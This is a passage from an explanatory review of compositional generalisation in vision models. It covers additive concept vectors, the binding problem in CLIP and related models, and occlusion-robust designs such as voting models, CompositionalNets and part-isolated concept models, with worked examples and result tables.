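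The calculation uses only the vectors for whole pictures. These determine the difference between red and blue, which is the same for cars as for cups. In this respect, the colours meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition that a symbol contribute about the same thing wherever it occurs. The picture vectors don't determine the separate vectors for "blue" and "car", because adding (1, 1) to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both object vectors would leave every picture's vector unchanged.

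Researchers often train a linear readout to turn a vector into a label. The readout computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each colour and picks the colour with the highest sum. Researchers can train the readout on some combinations and test it on the others.

### Variety and quantity of training data

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which combinations a network met in training. They gave each of two concepts n values, which makes n² combinations, and trained the network on k combinations for each value. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the design looks like this:

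| | Cube | Sphere | Cone | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test | test |
| Yellow | test | training | training | test |
| Green | test | test | training | training |
| Blue | training | test | test | training |

Every colour and every shape appears in exactly two training combinations, so none is rarer than the others. Pictures of the same combination differ in other ways, such as position or background.

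The researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch to report both concepts, using several image datasets that included coloured digits, simple shapes and computer-generated animals. They used the test results to choose the best stage of training, which favoured the networks and would not be allowed in a competition.

With three values per concept and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and often failed on new ones. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to well below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because each test picture shows a digit in the one colour it never had in training, so a network that uses colour as a clue to the digit will rule out the right answer. Accuracy fell much less for other concepts, such as the orientation of shapes in one collection, where it fell by only 3%.

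Adding more pictures of the same combinations helped little. With three values per concept and k = 1, the researchers increased the training set from 7,500 pictures to 30,000, and up to 120,000 for two of the collections. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

This is weaker evidence against scale than it seems. When k = 1, each colour occurs with only one shape. If all the red things are cubes and all the cubes are red, nothing in the training data shows whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. More red cubes would not resolve the ambiguity, and a person learning the labels from these pictures alone would face it too.

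The evidence that variety helps is stronger. In one experiment, accuracy on new combinations improved when the researchers increased the number of values, keeping the number of training pictures fixed and always leaving out one combination per value. Accuracy also improved when they kept the number of values fixed and increased k.

They then looked at what happened inside the networks as the share of combinations in the training data grew. To test whether the internal vectors contained the concepts at all, they trained a new linear readout on pictures of every combination.

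| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a fresh readout trained on all combinations | Original network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most collections |

In the middle range, the network's vectors therefore contained enough information to identify both concepts in a new combination, but its own readout often failed to use it. Additive structure became strong only at the top of the range. The researchers measured it with R², the share of the variation among vectors that the sum of concept vectors accounts for:

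R² = 1 − (squared distances from the sums) / (squared distances from the average vector).

R², which is 1 for a perfect sum, exceeded 0.8 once the networks had trained on more than three quarters of the combinations. More varied training data improved both additivity and accuracy. The researchers did not vary additivity directly, so the experiment does not show that additivity causes the accuracy.

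Networks that need to see most combinations before they can handle the rest also fall well short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Ordinary training data covers a much smaller share of them. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, most possible pairings of nouns and adjectives never occur. Uselis and colleagues give "melted apple" as one example of a rare or missing pair.

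### When two combinations per value are enough

Far fewer combinations are needed if the internal vectors are already additive. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the concept vectors are also as independent of one another as possible, two combinations per concept value are enough to build a linear readout that classifies all the others correctly.

In the table of colours and shapes, comparing red cubes with red spheres gives the difference between a cube and a sphere. Comparing red spheres with yellow spheres gives the difference between red and yellow, and comparing yellow spheres with yellow cones gives the difference between a sphere and a cone. Continuing in this way links every colour and shape, so one can calculate the vector for a green cube without having seen a green cube. With n colours and n shapes, there are 2n concept vectors, but one can be set arbitrarily because only differences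 matter, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Two combinations per value supply 2n vectors, which is just enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations predict the remaining 80. One combination per value would supply only 10 vectors for 19 unknowns.

The result applies to combinations rather than single photographs, because each of the 20 vectors would in practice be an average over many pictures, so that differences in position or lighting cancel out.

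The researchers used this procedure to test large networks that other teams had trained, including CLIP and DINOv2. They estimated the concept vectors from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify pictures of the other combinations. No network came close to perfect accuracy throughout, but in every collection the best one exceeded 90% on at least one concept. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 on concepts related to shape, such as scale and orientation. All the networks exceeded 90% in identifying the background behind computer-generated animals.

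The researchers also trained more flexible readouts on the same networks' vectors. All the pretrained networks did better on new combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all improved when the readout's training data covered more combinations.

In these tests, a combination is new to the readout but may not be new to the underlying network. CLIP's millions of training images presumably included both red and blue cars. Its results therefore show how neatly it has organised concepts that may have appeared together in training, and are weaker evidence of systematicity than the results of the networks trained from scratch.

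### Does generalisation require additive vectors?

A year later, the same researchers argued for the converse, that a network that generalises to new combinations must have additive vectors (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*). They also argued that changes in different concepts must be at right angles, so that the change from red to blue is perpendicular to the change from cube to sphere. The theorem does not require this of values of the same concept.

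The proof takes a trained network as given and considers the linear readouts that someone might train on its vectors. It assumes that each concept has two values and that the readouts learn by gradient descent on a standard loss function. It then requires divisibility, transferability and stability. Divisibility means that a readout can produce every combination of concept values. Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies all the others correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets give every picture the same probabilities.

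The permitted sets can be quite small. Three concepts with two values each give eight combinations, and one version of the theorem allows any five of them. Another version allows an anchor combination and the three that differ from it in a single concept. If the anchor is a small red cube, the other three are a large red cube, a small blue cube and a small red sphere.

The right angles matter because of how readouts learn. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Suppose a network places four pictures in one of the following two ways:

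| Picture | Changes at right angles | Changes not at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue cube | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red sphere | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Blue sphere | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

Both arrangements are perfectly additive, because the change from red to blue is (2, 0) for cubes and spheres alike. In both, the best boundary for a colour readout trained on the first three pictures is the vertical line where the first number equals 1, halfway between the red cube and the blue cube. The readout classifies everything to the right of this line as blue. The blue sphere's first number is 2 in the first arrangement, so the readout classifies it correctly, but it is 0 in the second, so the readout classifies it as red.

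The second arrangement has a correct boundary, since the two numbers add up to 0 for both red pictures and 2 for both blue ones. Ordinary training on three pictures does not find this boundary, but someone who estimated the concept vectors and built a readout from them would, which is why the 2025 result does not require right angles.

The full proof goes in the other direction and starts by assuming that the boundary is the same for every permitted training set. All the pictures of each colour must then lie at the same distance from the boundary. Changing the shape therefore has no effect on the colour score, so changes of shape are perpendicular to changes of colour. A change of colour must also shift every picture by the same amount in the same direction, which gives the additive structure.

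### What follows without the assumptions

The argument depends heavily on stability. If a readout only has to classify every combination correctly, the network's vectors need not be additive. In the first arrangement above, moving the blue sphere from (2, 2) to (5, 3) leaves it on the blue side of the colour boundary and on the sphere side of a horizontal shape boundary. Every label is still correct, but the vectors are no longer additive, because additivity would require the blue sphere to be at (2, 2), given the positions of the other three pictures. Uselis and colleagues construct similar cases in which linear readouts are perfectly accurate even though R² is as low as 0.32.

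This arrangement is fragile. If the colour readout is trained on the red sphere, the blue cube and the moved blue sphere instead, the new boundary runs exactly through the red cube, so the readout cannot classify the cube's colour. Without stability, boundaries can shift like this when the training set changes, or pass very close to the pictures.

The paper describes exact stability as an idealisation, and no real network satisfies it. The theorem therefore shows that additive, perpendicular vectors are necessary for an unusually dependable kind of generalisation, a narrower result than the title suggests. A network that got nearly all new combinations right, with probabilities that varied a little from one training set to another, would be systematic by any ordinary standard, but the theorem doesn't constrain its vectors.

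The restriction to linear readouts is easier to defend, because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorise a separate response to every vector, and almost any network would then pass. The restriction to two values per concept leaves a real gap, because the researchers also test networks on concepts with many values. The additive form is a natural extension of the theorem to those concepts, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

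To classify all combinations of m concepts with linear readouts, a network needs vectors of at least m numbers, regardless of stability or how the readout learns. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, so two numbers per picture are not enough. This minimum depends on the number of concepts, not on how many values each has. One version of CLIP uses vectors of 512 numbers, so linear readouts could not separate every combination of more than 512 concepts.

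The researchers measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models of various sizes approach the ideal. One of their three main image sets contains 180,000 combinations of colour, shape, size, orientation and position. With perfect additivity, 49 concept vectors would reproduce all of them. The networks' R² values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Changes in different concepts were close to perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

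An R² of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers rescale the vectors before calculating R² so that a few strong directions cannot dominate the score. Yet in one illustration with two-dimensional vectors, a representation with no information about the second concept still scored 0.564 after rescaling, down from 0.991. The comparison with the random baseline is therefore more informative than the score itself.

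Networks with higher R² also classified new combinations more accurately. The researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The relationship held in all three collections and for other amounts of training data. The theory predicts this relationship, but a generally better network might have both a higher R² and more accurate readouts for some other reason.

### Adding objects to a scene

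These experiments mostly concern the attributes of a single object. A scene with several objects raises the question of whether a network's vectors also combine object by object. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, tested this with computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They took two different scenes, A and C, and added the same objects at the same places in both to make scenes B and D. If objects contribute additively, the two changes should be equal:

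z(B) − z(A) = z(D) − z(C).

The four vectors then form a parallelogram, like the four cars and cups.

But raw pixel values can pass this test without any recogniser. Suppose a pixel has brightness 10 in scene A, where it shows the background, and 200 in scene B, where it shows a new cube. If it also shows the background in scene C, then B − A + C gives 200, which matches scene D. The arithmetic fails only when objects overlap. If a nearer object with brightness 80 covers that spot in scenes C and D, it hides the cube in D, so the pixel there is still 80, but the arithmetic gives 270.

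Xie and colleagues therefore used scenes in which objects hide parts of one another. They gave a network credit only if it did better than raw pixels, and they included the picture produced by pixel arithmetic as a decoy. They also corrected for networks that give all pictures similar vectors, because a network that gave every picture the same vector would satisfy the equation trivially.

They found that the leading models for separating a scene into objects were less compositional than expected, especially compared with the pixels. Most of these models learn by reconstructing simple scenes, so the result does not transfer directly to CLIP or DINO. But it does show that additivity in a model is weak evidence of composition unless one knows how additive the pixels already are.

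### The binding problem

Even perfect additivity has a serious limit when a scene contains several objects. If a network adds up the vectors for everything in the picture, a red cube with a blue sphere gives

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

A blue cube with a red sphere gives the same four vectors as a red cube with a blue sphere, and therefore the same sum. No readout, however flexible, can tell the two scenes apart, because its input is the same for both. Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object, and the difficulty of doing this with combined features is called the binding problem.

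A network like this could pass the parallelogram test, because adding a blue cube would shift the vector by u(blue) + u(cube) in every scene. The network would also satisfy the principle of compositionality, as BagNets do.

One solution is to give each pairing its own vector, so that "red cube" is not the sum of "red" and "cube". The two scenes then get different sums. But if the vectors for the pairings are unrelated, the network cannot predict the vector for a new pairing. This is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn described, in which John-as-lover is unrelated to John-as-beloved.

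Multiplication can preserve both binding and systematicity. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and likewise let cube be (1, 0) and sphere (0, 1). Multiplying each number for colour by each number for shape gives four products per object, in the order red–cube, red–sphere, blue–cube, blue–sphere. The products for a red cube and a blue sphere add up to (1, 0, 0, 1), while those for a blue cube and a red sphere add up to (0, 1, 1, 0). The rule works for any pairing, including new ones. However, the number of products grows quickly, as 100 numbers for colour and 100 for shape make 10,000 products.

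Both studies by Uselis and colleagues leave binding aside. The 2026 paper states that a list of concept values cannot capture which attributes belong to which objects, or how objects are arranged. Its opening example is a picture of a person on a cat, which a network must handle after seeing only cats on people. To pass the paper's test, the network would have to recognise that the picture contains a person and a cat, but not which of them is on top.

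### Captions with the same words

Image-text models such as CLIP make binding easy to test, because researchers can have the model choose between two captions that contain the same words. Each item in *Winoground* (Thrush and colleagues, 2022) has two pictures and two captions whose words are identical but in different orders, and each caption fits one of the pictures. A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score and could not match them correctly. The models of the time did little better than chance.

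Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, found similar failures when they swapped attributes or reversed relations in captions. They traced the problem partly to training, in which a model learns to match each picture to its own caption among many unrelated ones. The words alone are usually enough to do this. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, the model doesn't need to work out which is eating which. Adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers during training improved the results, much as Hill had predicted for well-chosen wrong answers.

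In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis and colleagues tested the two abilities separately with pictures of simple objects. CLIP could combine an adjective and a noun when the picture contained one object, but its performance dropped sharply when it had to match attributes to the right object in a picture of two. One would expect this result from largely additive vectors.

Some tests of this kind are better evidence than others. In *A good CREPE needs more than just sugar*, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) examined later benchmarks in which only one of the captions is ever correct. They found that simple rules that don't use the picture, such as choosing the caption to which a language model assigns a higher probability, did about as well as CLIP. *Winoground* avoids this weakness because each of its captions is right for one picture and wrong for the other.

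### Information that the matching step loses

In *CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model cross-modally but not uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP's vectors contain information about binding, contrary to what had been the natural conclusion for some time. A readout trained on the image vectors alone could identify which colour belonged to which object, and so could one trained on the text vectors. The information was lost when CLIP compared an image with a caption.

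A small invented example shows how this can happen. The first number in each vector represents the words or objects present, and the other numbers represent how they are paired.

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Caption vector | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

Each pair of vectors distinguishes the two scenes, but the image network encodes the pairing in the second number and the text network encodes it in the third. CLIP compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and here every image has a cosine of 0.5 with both captions. Moving the third number of each caption vector into second place gives the right caption a cosine of 1 and the wrong one a cosine of 0.

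Koishigarina and colleagues made this kind of correction by learning a linear transformation of CLIP's text vectors, which substantially improved CLIP's matching without retraining either network. Uselis and colleagues connect this result with their own finding that a new readout can identify concepts that a network's original readout gets wrong. In both cases, a wrong final answer is poor evidence that the internal vector lacks the information.

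This changes how to interpret the earlier tests. CLIP's matching scores are nearly the same for the two scenes, so they lose the information about how the parts are joined, but its internal vectors preserve the difference. The vectors therefore cannot be purely additive across objects, even if they are roughly additive within each object.

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually receive a separate vector for each region of the picture instead of one vector for the whole. That removes the bottleneck in CLIP's matching, but binding errors remain possible. In *Understanding the limits of vision language models through the lens of the binding problem* (2025), Campbell, Rane and colleagues found that such models made more mistakes when a scene contained many objects with overlapping features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Assouel, Campbell and Webb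 reported that some of these models track objects by position, using internal codes that do not depend on what the objects are.

If that is right, training has given the models something like the separate places for "lover" and "loved" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's account. Both studies predate the leading multimodal models of 2026, so their error rates may no longer apply, but their findings about the kind of mechanism involved are more lasting.

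### Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

An object and its background can also form a new combination. Someone who recognises a television in a living room will generally recognise one in a forest. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how well recognisers identify objects as the background becomes less suitable.

They removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gap with an image-editing network, and pasted in objects cut out of other photographs. To decide how well an object suited a background, they compared its class with the class of the object originally there. The final layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists for two classes, their distance is

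1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ).

The researchers combined the distances from ten networks and ranked all the classes by their distance from each background's original class. For a background that had contained a jacamar, a tropical bird, the closest classes would usually be other birds.

Accuracy declined steadily with distance in all 35 networks tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most dissimilar pairings than for the most similar ones. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the size and position of the pasted objects and, in a separate sample, for visible edges.

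A fully systematic recogniser would show no decline, because the object is equally visible in every scene. The networks still recognised many objects in places where they had probably never seen them, but they also relied on the scenery. When the researchers showed six representative networks only the backgrounds, the networks named the missing object's class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

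The steady decline is an average over many pictures, so it shows that there is no general point at which recognition collapses. As with random masking, recognition may still fail suddenly in individual pictures.

With most backgrounds, accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, but with some it rose. Natural scenes accounted for most of the decline, while increases were more common with scenes of human surroundings. A simple sum of evidence could produce both patterns. A forest may raise the scores of many forest animals, including both the pasted bird and the birds the network might confuse it with. Bersch and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the difference between backgrounds unexplained.

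The steady decline also depends on how one measures distance. It appeared with distances from several classifiers and with readouts trained on networks that had learned without labels. Distances based on CLIP's text vectors, or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, gave differently shaped curves. The researchers have not compared their measure with human judgements of similarity, so "unfitting" here means unfitting by the standards of image classifiers.

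To find out where recognition failed, they examined a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which combines information from its patch vectors into one summary vector and uses that to classify the picture. In some errors, many of the patch vectors indicated the right object, but the summary vector led to a wrong label. The correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases.

The researchers tried to recover these answers by choosing the runner-up when the network was unsure and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a compact group. With an added condition on how different the two classes were, the rule corrected 4,277 of the errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, but the researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to choose the rule, so the gain on new pictures could be smaller.

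These errors resemble CLIP's failures in matching, since the network has information about the object that its final answer does not reflect. But they explain only part of the decline. In most of the additional errors that appeared as the backgrounds became less suitable, few patches pointed to the right object. An unfamiliar background can therefore affect how the network represents the object's own patches, before it combines them into an answer.

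## Recognisers built to combine parts

If recognisers fail because their parts do not combine properly, designs that make the parts combine should fail less. Researchers have built several such designs since 2017 and tested them on hidden objects and new combinations. A design can control how the network represents each part, how it joins the parts, or both.

### Features that do not depend on the surroundings

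Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, show an example in which a cup next to an aeroplane greatly changes VGG's features in the aeroplane's region. They devised a training rule to prevent this. Let X be an image, m a mask that is 1 on one object and 0 elsewhere, and φ the part of the network up to some layer. The rule is

φ(m · X) = p(m) · φ(X),

where p(m) is the mask shrunk to the size of the layer. On the left, one blanks out everything except the object and then computes the features. On the right, one computes the features of the full picture and then blanks out those that lie outside the object. As in the principle of compositionality for language, both routes have to end in the same place.

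No useful network could obey this rule for every mask. Some masks leave only a single pixel, so each feature could depend only on the pixels at its own position, and none could detect even an edge. Stone and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to whole objects, which people had outlined in the training pictures. Features within an object can still interact in any way, so the rule separates the objects in a scene but not the parts of an object, such as a car's wheels and windows.

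During training, two copies of the network share the same weights. One receives the full picture, and the other receives a single object on a blank background. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training adds a penalty for differences between the two copies' features:

Σₙ λₙ ‖φₙ(object alone) − m′ · φₙ(full picture)‖²,

where n runs over the layers and λₙ sets how much each one counts. In the main version, the mask m′ removes only the other objects, so the penalty also discourages responses to the background. The method worked best in the last convolutional and pooling layers. After training, the network classifies ordinary pictures and no longer needs the outlines.

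Training on isolated objects might help a network even without the rule, so Stone and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on a mixture of full pictures and the same objects against a black background, as a control. They report that the rule consistently improved recognition over networks trained without it. But when they cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other scenes, the rule helped about as much with the original photographs as with the pasted objects. If the benefit came mainly from ignoring misleading surroundings, one would expect it to be larger for the pasted objects.

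### Votes from visible pieces

Stone and colleagues let the network learn how an object's parts combine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, instead wrote a rule for combining small pieces into vehicle parts, such as wheels and headlights.

They showed VGG-16 pictures of six kinds of vehicle and sorted the feature vectors from one of its later layers into clusters, about 200 for cars. Image patches whose vectors fall in the same cluster look alike. Most clusters correspond to one to four vehicle parts, and some correspond to backgrounds such as sky or railway tracks. The researchers then measured where each cluster tends to occur relative to each part. If a cluster represents the top of a wheel, for example, finding it is evidence for a wheel centred slightly lower.

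Each cluster's vote for a part depends on how closely the picture matches the cluster and on whether the match is in the right place. For the first, the researchers use the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of so close a match when the part is present divided by its probability when the part is absent. The score for a part at a given location is

Σᵥ max(0, voteᵥ),

where v runs over the clusters that best indicate the part.

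The zero keeps occluded clusters from lowering the score. In a made-up example, three visible clusters give a wheel votes of 3, 2 and 2, and a guitar covering the place where a fourth should be produces a vote of −5. A plain sum would give 2, but the rule counts the −5 as zero and gives 7. However, the rule also ignores real evidence against a wheel, such as a visible car door where the tyre should be.

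Wang and colleagues compared this method with Faster R-CNN, an object-detection network they trained to find the same parts. Neither method was trained on occluded vehicles. The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, and are higher when a method finds more of the parts with fewer false alarms.

| Share of the vehicle covered | Faster R-CNN | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 53.1 |
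| 20% to 40% | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| 40% to 60% | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| 60% to 80% | 18.0 | 20.1 |

Voting did better under occlusion, but only by two or three points on average, and it still lost most of its accuracy. The results also varied widely between objects. Under the heaviest occlusion, voting scored 54.3 on the parts of bicycles, compared with 37.4 for Faster R-CNN, but only 9.5 on the parts of buses, compared with 18.2.

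### People and models under extreme occlusion

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, added a second stage that combines parts into whole vehicles. The first stage finds parts by voting, much as Wang and colleagues did. The second stage divides the picture into a four-by-four grid, a two-by-two grid and a single cell covering the whole picture. It records the highest score for each part in each cell, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the type of vehicle it reports. In the trained model, for instance, a number plate low in the picture counts strongly towards "bus".

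The test used 500 pictures, each showing one of five types of vehicle behind two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture. In 77% of the pictures, the objects covered 60% to 80% of the vehicle. The models had trained only on unobstructed vehicles.

| | Accuracy without occlusion | Accuracy with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet | 90.1% | 54.0% |
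| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Two-stage model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Two-stage model, ignoring where the parts are | 89.9% | 58.9% |
| Two-stage model, with Faster R-CNN finding the parts | 91.2% | 47.5% |

The figure for people is somewhat generous. Participants had unlimited time and could type any name they liked, and the researchers discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers because they matched either none of the five types or more than one. Counting all these as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, still higher than any model's.

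The two-stage model recognised only 22 more of the occluded pictures than VGG16, and it was trained with labels for 113 kinds of vehicle part that VGG16 didn't have. But the labels alone can't explain its advantage, because the versions in the last two rows had the same labels and did worse than VGG16. Using the parts' locations raised the model's accuracy by 3 percentage points on clear pictures and by 8 on occluded ones. This is better evidence for composition than the comparison with VGG16, because the versions with and without locations find parts in the same way and differ only in how they combine them.

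Zhu and colleagues also tested AlexNet with a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that completes partial patterns. Adding the Hopfield network raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks covered the objects, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% when real objects covered them. One reason they suggest is that real objects also activate misleading features, which make the original pattern harder to recover.

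### CompositionalNets

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Kortylewski, He and colleagues, introduces networks that estimate which features come from an occluder and discount them. These CompositionalNets keep the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16 but replace the final layers, which turn features into class scores, with a generative model. For each class, this model gives the probability of finding particular features at particular positions.

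The convolutional layers first turn the picture into a grid of feature vectors. The model compares each vector with a set of clusters, which resemble those of Wang and colleagues. Each class has templates that specify how often each cluster occurs at each position. A template for a car seen from the side, for example, expects tyres near the bottom left and bottom right. Because a car looks different from the front, each class has four templates, which tend to represent different viewpoints. If fₚ is the feature vector at position p, the template gives it the probability

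Eₚ = Σₖ αₚₖ P(fₚ | cluster k),

where αₚₖ is how often the template expects cluster k at that position.

An occluder model gives the same feature vector another probability, Oₚ. The researchers fitted this model to random pictures that contained none of the target objects, so it describes what clutter generally looks like, and it makes the same predictions at every position. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the features better. The score of a template is

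s = Σₚ max(ln Eₚ, ln Oₚ),

where both probabilities also include a fixed estimate of how often something covers a position. The score of a class is that of its best template.

Suppose a picture has three positions and a tree covers the third. The car template gives the features log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −12, and the bus template gives −4 at each position. The totals are −14 for "car" and −12 for "bus", so "bus" wins because of the tree. If an occluder model gives −5 at every position, that −5 replaces the car template's −12. The car's score becomes −7, the bus's remains −12, and "car" wins.

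The occluder model thus limits how much any one position can count against a class. Since ln Oₚ is the same for every class, the ranking of templates depends only on

Σₚ max(0, ln(Eₚ / Oₚ)).

This is the same voting rule, but the zero has a clearer meaning: a position adds nothing when clutter explains its features at least as well as the object does. Evidence adds up gradually within each template, and the templates are joined by a logical "or", so the object only has to match the template for one viewpoint.

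Kortylewski and colleagues tested the networks on photographs of vehicles behind real obstacles. Some networks were trained only on pictures of unobstructed vehicles, while others were also trained on pictures with square masks, or on pictures with pasted objects and patches of white, noise or texture.

| Network and training | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, clear pictures only | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
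| VGG-16, with masks | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, with pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet, clear pictures only | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| CompositionalNet, with masks | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| CompositionalNet, with pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The CompositionalNet in the table combines models built on two layers of VGG-16, and it lost no accuracy on unobstructed vehicles. A version built only on the earlier layer scored 97.7% on them, 1.4 points below VGG-16. On another set of vehicle pictures, an older compositional model had scored 92.1%, compared with 99.2% for VGG-16, so the loss of accuracy from composition had shrunk considerably.

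The layer matters because deeper features depend on larger regions of the picture, so an occluder can disturb the feature vectors of parts it does not cover. When pasted objects covered 60% to 80% of a vehicle, the version built on the earlier layer scored 88.1% and the one built on the later layer scored 72.8%. A good rule for combining parts is therefore less useful when a part's features depend on what is next to it. Stone and colleagues tried to solve this problem.

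### Correct rules applied to misread parts

The same problem can prevent a model from recognising new combinations, even when its rule for combining parts is perfect. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) examined concept-based models, which list the parts they detect and then use that list to determine the class. The list looks like a justification for the answer. The researchers call the answer a certificate if the listed parts fit exactly one class.

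Their main test uses FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with 50 classes. Each class is a unique combination of five kinds of part, including beaks, wings and tails. The researchers left ten classes out of the training data but made sure every variant of every part still appeared in it. They also gave the models a correct table listing the parts of all 50 classes. A model that identified the parts correctly could therefore recognise a bird from a class it had never seen.

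In a joint concept model, a single network identifies all the parts from the whole image. This model issued certificates for 46% of the images from the ten new classes, and 93% of those certificates were wrong. A concept embedding model represents each part variant with a vector instead of a single score, and 94% of its certificates were wrong. Most of the errors named a familiar class.

Since the table was correct, the errors must have come from identifying the parts. The joint model identified each kind of part with at least 94% accuracy in familiar classes, but it identified tails with only 26% accuracy in new classes. In one example, a new bird differed from a familiar one only in its wing. The model predicted the wing that had appeared with the bird's beak in training, and certified the bird as the familiar class.

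Ngo and colleagues call this a cross-concept shortcut. To measure it, they covered one part and checked how much less often the model gave another part the variant that usually accompanied the first. The drop averaged 5.5 percentage points for the joint model. The output for "wing" partly depends on the beak, so it lacks the stable meaning that Fodor and Pylyshyn required of symbols, and looking up the parts in a correct table cannot fix this.

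The researchers' alternative, OCVE, has a separate reader for each part. One network outlines the parts without identifying their variants. Each reader then receives a small crop containing its part, with everything outside the outline painted grey. If the outlining network cannot find a part, or the reader's confidence is too low, the system reports the part as unseen. It certifies a class only if the remaining parts rule out every other class.

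| Design | New-class images certified | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joint concept model | 46% | 93.3% |
| Separate readers, each using the full image | 32% | 33.0% |
| One network, with features averaged within each part | 37% | 13.8% |
| OCVE: separate readers, each using its own crop | 52% | 0.4% |

Neither separate networks nor complete isolation of the parts was essential. A single network that processed the five crops one at a time was wrong in 0.9% of its certificates. When each crop was three times the size of its part and contained 2.7 other parts on average, the error rate was 0.8%. Something about training on the full image raises the error rate, but Ngo and colleagues have not established what.

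The design worked less well on photographs. On traffic signs with new combinations of symbol and frame, it lowered the share of wrong certificates from 99.8% to 67%, which would still be too high for practical use. Most of the remaining errors came from misread pictograms, particularly rare ones. On photographs of unfamiliar bird species, 17.7% of the certificates were wrong, compared with 34.3% for a joint model that certified the same share of images. Isolation also reduced accuracy on familiar classes. On FunnyBirds, OCVE's accuracy on these classes was 60.5%, compared with 69.6% for the joint model. Perfect readers would have scored 72%, because many of the pictures lack some parts.

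### Training data, scale and redundancy

These designs change more than the way parts combine, so their advantages may have other causes. Training VGG-16 with pasted occluders removes much of the difference between it and CompositionalNets. Only 73 photographs in the test had 60% to 80% of the vehicle covered. VGG-16 recognised 46 of them after training on clear pictures and 59 after training with pasted occluders. The CompositionalNet recognised 63 after training on clear pictures and 66 after training with pasted occluders. The change in training data therefore reduced VGG-16's gap with the CompositionalNet trained on clear pictures from 17 photographs to 4.

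In a longer paper with the same title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) call the benefits of such training limited, which seems too dismissive given these numbers. Still, when both were trained on the same pictures, the CompositionalNet did better than VGG-16 at every level of occlusion, so the training data does not explain all of its advantage.

Training also explains part of the concept models' failure. By convention, researchers train these models to report every part of a bird, including parts the picture doesn't show, which encourages the models to guess the missing parts from the visible ones. Ngo and colleagues retrained the models on only the visible parts, which they identified with the outlining network. The error rate fell from 33% to 5.6% for separate readers using the full image, but only to 60% for the joint model. Randomly erasing parts in the training pictures barely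 helped the joint model, and swapping parts between birds lowered its error rate to 71%.

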